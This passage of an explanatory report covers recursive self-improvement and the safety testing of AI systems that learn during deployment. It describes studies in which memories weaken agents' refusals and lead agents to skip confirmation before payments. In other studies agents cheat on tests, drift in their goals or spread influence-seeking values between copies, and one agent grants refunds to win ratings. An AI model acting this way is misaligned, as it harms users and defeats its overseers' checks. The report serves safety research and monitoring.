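These tasks are also tiny compared with developing a language model. On one sequence, GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage over the reset agent in efficiency and final score shrank as the time limit rose from 15 to 60 minutes, because the reset agent had time to catch up. Memory might still help more in projects where rediscovering a lesson takes weeks, but this experiment did not test such projects.

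### Agents that change how they work

In the same study, Opus 5 rewrote its own working rules after failing a task. It had started by launching a large set of experiments and had saved no answer when time ran out. It correctly diagnosed the mistake and wrote a rule to save a valid answer within about three minutes, before any tuning. On a later task, it followed the rule but made only two valid attempts and scored 0.978, while the reset agent made eight and scored 0.998. The computer was also overloaded during these runs, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. This change to its research procedure prevented one kind of failure but also led Opus 5 to explore less.

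In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and other institutions presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that makes larger changes. It edits the code of its own harness, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 per cent while the underlying model's weights stayed frozen. It also did better than a control in which the original agent made all the changes. This is direct evidence of an agent getting better at improving itself, though the case is unusually favourable because editing a harness is a programming task.

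Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses Gemini models to write and test variations of a program. It sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. A model therefore helped to train its successors, but the benefit was small.

Systems that change their own weights have not gone as far. SEAL learns to write its own training data, but people set the procedure that turns those data into new weights. The *Continual Learning Exam* places such differences on a five-tier scale. At the first tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns and when. At the second, the agent decides both itself, and at the third, it adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields. At the fourth, it designs its own research on a given problem, and at the fifth, it also chooses the problems. The paper puts current products at the first tier, with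 signs of the second.

### How strong the feedback has to be

A loop can be real and still lead nowhere dramatic. Suppose one unit of improvement helps produce k more units in the next round, each of those produces k more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

With k at 0.5, the total is 2, so feedback doubles the original improvement and then dies out. With k at 0.9, the total is 10. If k is exactly 1, every round adds as much as the last, and if it is above 1, every round adds more, so in both cases the total has no limit.

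Small changes in k matter most when k is close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models two features of real research that the formula leaves out. One is the delay before an improvement speeds up research. With k at 0.9, the original improvement and six further rounds produce about half the eventual total. Those six rounds take three years if each has to wait six months for a new model, but six weeks if each takes a week. Learning during use could therefore speed up the loop without raising k.

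The other feature is that improvements become harder to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents have so far mostly found low-hanging fruit. Suppose k starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round. Progress accelerates at first, but the total reaches only about 8.4, less than with a steady k of 0.9. So early acceleration would not prove that the loop can sustain itself.

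### Estimating the strength of the current loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their main condition multiplies three quantities, and the product plays the role of k:

k = (return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on capability)

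For the return to research, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the third quantity is 6.5. The loop sustains itself if the middle quantity is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

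To estimate the actual figure, the team compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

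Dividing 9 by 15 gives a k of roughly 0.6, and therefore a total of about 2.5. By this estimate, feedback considerably amplifies the progress that comes from adding people and chips, but it would fade without them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make k lower. But 9 per cent is an average over the period, and the effect has probably been rising, so the current figure could be higher.

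The conclusion also depends heavily on the return to research. The paper uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cites an estimate of ten times. With the higher figure and all else equal, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. If research effort is growing faster than threefold, the threshold rises. It is therefore the best available estimate, but not a firm finding, that current loops are too weak. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

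Several bottlenecks could keep k low. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as new ideas, and better algorithms may help only when companies also build larger models. AI may also speed up some steps more than others. If training has two steps that each take half the time, and AI makes one of them almost instant, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast because the other step still takes as long as before.

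Economic loops could also strengthen the feedback. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. Patel's pooled learning would work partly this way, since copies at work would generate both revenue and experience. Cunningham and colleagues describe these loops but leave them out of the calculation, partly because the larger ones are slower.

### What AI companies report

AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research, according to companies' own figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August 2026. In August, over 90 per cent of the work was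 at least at AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction, but no measured area had reached AL5.

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It acknowledges that lines of code overstate productivity. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

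OpenAI's published figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026 the company said, in a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows daily AI spending for the median OpenAI researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

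These figures are consistent with the estimate of a weak loop, which itself relies on Anthropic's poll. They measure how much work AI does, while k depends on how much that work speeds up the next improvement. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

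Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. It argues that most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so the gains will compound even if people still choose the research directions. This could happen, but only if faster work overcomes the limits on computing, review and new ideas.

The figures are also hard to check. Anthropic built its index from internal documents, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work.

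### Could frozen models do it without learning on the job?

An AI company can automate its research with models that never learn during use. It can run a frozen model on thousands of problems, use the results to train a better one, and repeat. The company and its models then form a system that improves itself, although no individual model changes after release.

Anthropic tests each new Claude release by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Each model's weights stayed fixed during the test and it learned only from its attempts there, so the gain from one release to the next came from ordinary retraining.

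Patel doubts that frozen models can get all the way to recursive self-improvement. Some researchers expect automated AI researchers to come first and then solve continual learning. He finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. However, a researcher can build a machine that has an ability the researcher lacks. Patel's argument would be stronger if months of research required experience that can't be recorded in notes. The EdgeBench runs offer some evidence against this for shorter periods, since agents that lost their context every two hours but kept their files did about as well as agents that worked continuously.

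Learning during use is not sufficient for recursive self-improvement either. An assistant could learn every customer's invoice layout without contributing anything to AI research. In *Continual AutoResearch*, most agents learned from earlier tasks but did not produce better final solutions.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that AI must learn on the job before it can speed up its own development. Learning on the job could still speed up the loop by passing on lessons in hours instead of at the next release, or broaden it by improving skills that are hard to train in advance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the reverse could also happen, with AI accelerating first in narrow skills such as optimising code and then discovering algorithms that learn efficiently during deployment.

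### A result that would serve as an early warning

The clearest warning of recursive self-improvement would be an agent whose rate of improvement keeps rising while its base model, budget and human help stay the same. Researchers could measure this by adapting the control used for the Darwin Gödel Machine. At each round, the original and modified agents would each try to improve the same starting harness with the same budget. If the modified agent repeatedly improved it more, that would indicate that the agent had become better at making improvements.

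The size of successive gains would then show how strong the loop is. Gains of 10, 6 and 3.6 points suggest a k of 0.6, while gains of 10, 10.5 and 11 would be a reason for alarm, especially if they also appeared in real language-model training and in repeated runs. In *Continual AutoResearch*, the corresponding sign would be a lead that remained at the deadline and grew from one task to the next, even after allowing for a faster start.

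A related METR test uses NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a further 1 per cent speed-up takes people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for a speed-up of about 4 per cent. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve code that people had already optimised, and they made only small contributions. An agent that could achieve a 1 per cent speed-up for less than the human cost would be a useful researcher. If its cost kept falling as the same frozen model gained experience, learning during use would be contributing to recursive self-improvement.

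Inside an AI company, the equivalent sign would be research productivity that rises by more than about 15 per cent for each point on the capabilities index, with staff and computing held constant. Outsiders cannot currently calculate this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. They ask companies to publish that figure, the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. In a report described by Axios, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also warn that policymakers depend too heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

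## Testing a system that keeps changing after release

Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities before release. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an institute usually receives a model, tests it and writes a report before the developer releases it. The report stays useful only if the model people use behaves like the one the institute tested. A frozen system meets this condition until the developer ships a new version, but a system that learns during use may not.

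### How the assumption weakens

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that release tests rest on the assumption that a system behaves the same way for every user and at every later date. In-context learning weakens both parts of this assumption, but only within a session. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents tended to break their instructions more often as a session went on, and readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. Testers can partly allow for this by running long sessions before release.

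With an external store, each user's system can move further from the tested one over many sessions. When learning changes the weights, clearing the store doesn't restore the tested system. The Oxford article considers a store less of a problem because people can delete a harmful document from it. But they have to know which document is harmful, and the experiments below show that notes alone can make a system less safe.

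Developers can retest a model after every change when all users share it, as Cursor does with its frequent updates to Composer. But this becomes impractical when each user's system learns separately. If a million assistants each saved one lesson a day and each round of tests cost $100, testing every change would cost $100 million a day. Chan adds in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that the reinforcement learning that teaches models to behave well is also too expensive to repeat continually.

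### Weaker refusals

Several research teams have observed agents becoming less safe through experience with harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of ordinary web or household tasks and then asked them to do harmful ones. The models' weights stayed frozen. With a fixed memory, all seven models carried out more harmful tasks on all three safety tests.

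Another test used a memory that kept growing during use. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that five models carried out. In the last column, extra instructions of the same length replace the memories.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
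| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer prompt therefore explains little of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the content of the memories, which showed the agents how to finish tasks but never when to refuse them. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe. Adding records of refusals limited the loss of safety, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

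*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4 per cent after it had collected strategies from ordinary programming tasks. The share of harmful requests it completed rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because many of its attempts failed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

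Weight updates can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves, and all of them had become less safe. Extra safety training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. These were research systems built on models that are now old. The Oxford article gives a hypothetical example of a commercial assistant that becomes less safe by learning that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason.

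### Narrow lessons that spread

Training on one narrow behaviour can change how a model acts elsewhere. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on specific kinds of misconduct led to misconduct in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a less harmful case, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. People directed the training in both cases, so the cases show that weight updates can have these side effects, but not that this has happened in a system learning on the fly.

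Lessons saved in notes can spread in a similar way, as researchers have observed in recent commercial models. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during small programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent saved a note about this. In a new session, it faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, where asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem.

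Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1 per cent of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81 per cent of runs and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task. The notes were about as harmful in everyday tasks as in programming.

The way the agents wrote the notes caused part of the problem. In an audit of 599 notes, 93 per cent were broader than the user's instruction. But even when the agents received the full transcript of the original session, they acted without the check in 10 to 60 per cent of runs. Better note-taking would therefore reduce the problem but not solve it.

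In another experiment, agents spent up to ten sessions correcting outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do. They then received programming problems whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74 per cent of attempts with its notes from the ten sessions, compared with 29 per cent without them. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the test, rose only from 18 to 19 per cent, so the effect is not inevitable. Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes scenarios to expose harm, and their figures don't measure how often such failures happen in real offices.

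### Goals revised by reflection

A system with a lasting memory might also change its own goals by thinking about them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on an AI safety research forum, describes an agent that faces a conflict between two of its goals, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, or a case for which its developers left no guidance. To decide, the agent adopts a more general principle and comes to see its earlier values as special cases of it, much like a person who moves from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. If the agent saves its conclusion, it may act on it from then on.

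The result could be better or worse than the original values. The main question is whether an agent that questions its intermediate steps would also question its highest goals. According to the essay, it probably would, partly because developers may encourage this kind of questioning, though several other researchers disagree.

This path is still theoretical, and the few related experiments give it little support. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents could rewrite the statements of values they worked under. On a preliminary reading, the statements became longer and more specific to the task, rather than simpler and broader. In one part of *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation in which agents could revise their own identities, only 8 of 75 did. Those runs lasted just 40 steps, so they are weak evidence about an agent that reflects for months.

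### Values that pass between copies

Copies of a model that share a memory could pass on values as well as facts. The essay cites researcher Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread more easily than others. Unlike other copies, one that wants lasting influence has a reason to write notes that shape later copies, so harmful values of this kind could spread even if they arose rarely.

People have observed this only indirectly, when some chatbot personas encouraged users to share prompts that recreate the persona in other chats. Direct spread through a shared memory is still a prediction. A related simulation suggests that testers would have to look at the whole group. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with different values in repeated conversations. With GPT-4o, only 1.9 per cent of these characters changed their values under the stricter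 criterion. Across models, however, the mix of values in the group could still become distorted.

Outsiders may also try to plant harmful material in a system's memory. Filters for malicious content can help prevent this, but they don't help when an agent draws the wrong lesson from harmless sessions.

### Mapping where a system can go

Because nobody can test every user's system after every change, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the paths that a system can take. They describe the system by its behavioural profile, which combines its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses). A profile has far fewer dimensions than the system's full state of weights and notes, and it allows comparisons between systems built in different ways. As the system learns, its profile moves along a trajectory.

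Before release, testers would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories. They could fix the sequence of tasks in advance, use simulated users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would switch off learning, measure the profile, and switch learning back on to continue the history. The results would show how likely ordinary use is to produce a harmful profile, and how easily an attacker could cause one.

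The same records could train a monitor for use after release. The monitor would use a system's current state and upcoming tasks to forecast its later profile. For example, it might estimate the chance that an invoice assistant will, within 50 sessions, start approving payments without asking.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) makes a simpler forecast within one session. It models the agent's work as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. It treats a safety violation as a state the agent cannot leave. Suppose an agent that has opened a private file has a 10 per cent chance at each step of sending it to the wrong person. Its chance of doing so within five steps is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, which would justify intervening at once.

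Even realistic simulated histories can miss rare bad outcomes. If 3,000 of them all end well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be as high as 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 1,000 people among a million users. Realism is also hard to achieve, because months of real work leave a chain of connected events that testers can't easily invent.

### Why forecasts may fail

A monitor can make good forecasts only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving alike, which they do not in a chaotic system. Suppose two copies differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour, and the difference doubles with every session. After 10 sessions, the difference is about 1. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only 10 sessions.

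The system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. An agent's memory could create one if the notes in it lead the agent to write more notes like them. If simulated histories start in similar conditions, they may all reach the same harmless attractor, and testers would learn nothing about the others.

Feedback between the system and its users complicates both problems, because each reply affects what the user does next. Shao and colleagues observed this in a simulated customer-service agent. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, then suddenly became much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and so learned to use refunds to win good ratings. The test shows that one event can redirect a system, but it was small, with ten questions at each check, and does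 not prove chaos. Models that trained their own weights declined gradually, which would be easier to forecast.

Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that one pair of histories that start almost alike and end far apart is enough to show that a system is sensitive to small initial differences, but no number of pairs that stay close can rule this out.

They also answer several objections to their proposal. One is that any general-purpose learner may be chaotic or have hidden attractors. They reply that only experiments on today's systems can settle this. Another is that filtering a system's output is enough. They argue that filters set up for the released version may miss new behaviour or catch it too late. A third is that testers already explore possible behaviours through fine-tuning and simulated attacks. They reply that such work does not account for what a particular system will experience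 in use. Researchers can fully test simpler learning systems after every step, but not a general assistant that learns separately for each user.

These replies show why present methods are inadequate, but they don't show that the alternative would work. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. If forecasts turn out to be unreliable, developers will have to restrict what systems can learn.

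### Limiting, checking and undoing changes

A developer could limit how much a system changes from the version that was tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest stopping the system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor detects trouble. According to the forum essay, every risk it discusses is much less severe when updates are limited and people can read them.

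Enforcing a limit requires a measure of change. *RADE* (2026) proposes the share of requests that two successive versions treat differently:

D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here x is a request and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome from version t, such as an answer, a refusal or a request for human help. If 12 of 1,000 test requests get a different type of outcome after an update, D is 0.012, and staff can inspect those 12. D doesn't count answers that get worse but are still answers, so testers also need to score correctness. Fifty updates that each change 1 per cent of outcomes could together change as many as half of them, so testers should also compare each version with the original release.

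*RADE* recommends testing with both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. Fresh requests matter because, as Chan warns, a system that is given the same test repeatedly may adapt to it. Testing a copy and then discarding it, as in tests of forgetting, would prevent the system from learning directly from the test.

Staff can read a system's notes to see what it has retained, but this is not a sufficient check. Liang and colleagues rated how broad each note was, and the ratings did not consistently predict which agents would act unsafely. For changes to the weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests tracking the internal features that make a model refuse requests, but methods for tracking these features as a model learns are not yet mature.

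Rollback has a similar weakness. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed hundreds of papers and found little evidence on whether removing a bad memory also repairs what the system derived from it. They argue that a proper test would let the system resume learning after the repair and check whether the problem returns.

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties through staged release, which means letting a system learn internally, testing a snapshot and releasing only that snapshot. This is a plausible course for companies whose systems can change without limit, according to the forum essay. The released system is then the same as the tested one, but customers can't use it to learn without limit. Competition from openly available systems that can learn this way could push companies to drop the precaution.

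### Learning from correction

The ability to learn could also make a system safer. If it misbehaved in a situation its developers did not foresee, they could correct it quickly and the correction would last. A written memory would give monitors more to examine, and an honest system could explain its earlier actions better if it remembered them. The forum essay suggests all of these benefits but says it is unclear whether a method that teaches skills well would also teach good conduct.

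Experiments show that corrections can go too far. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the stored refusals made agents safer but less useful. Liang and colleagues had users complain to agents that uncritical feedback had harmed them, and the agents saved notes about the complaints. With these notes, Opus 4.7 claimed in later sessions to find flaws in 60 per cent of sound arguments, compared with about 1 per cent without them.

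### Laws for a model that changes

Much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that parts of the EU's AI Act and of California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If a model gains new abilities in use, the computing power used to train it becomes a worse guide to what it can do, and an audit before release becomes less informative.

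Learning also makes it harder to decide who is liable. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care that its model does not discriminate, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but could hardly have foreseen it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. Rules that focus on a developer's conduct are also less effective, because important changes happen after the developer's work is done. Regulators could require continuous monitoring of individual copies, but this would threaten users' privacy. They could instead regulate how developers allow models to change.

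The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, is substantially modified. Changes through learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. The provider therefore has to know before release how the system may change, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want to use simulated histories to find this out. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

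AI companies can set triggers for new tests in their own safety frameworks. For example, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. This kind of trigger depends on the developer's own work on a model, so what one customer's assistant had learned would not set it off.
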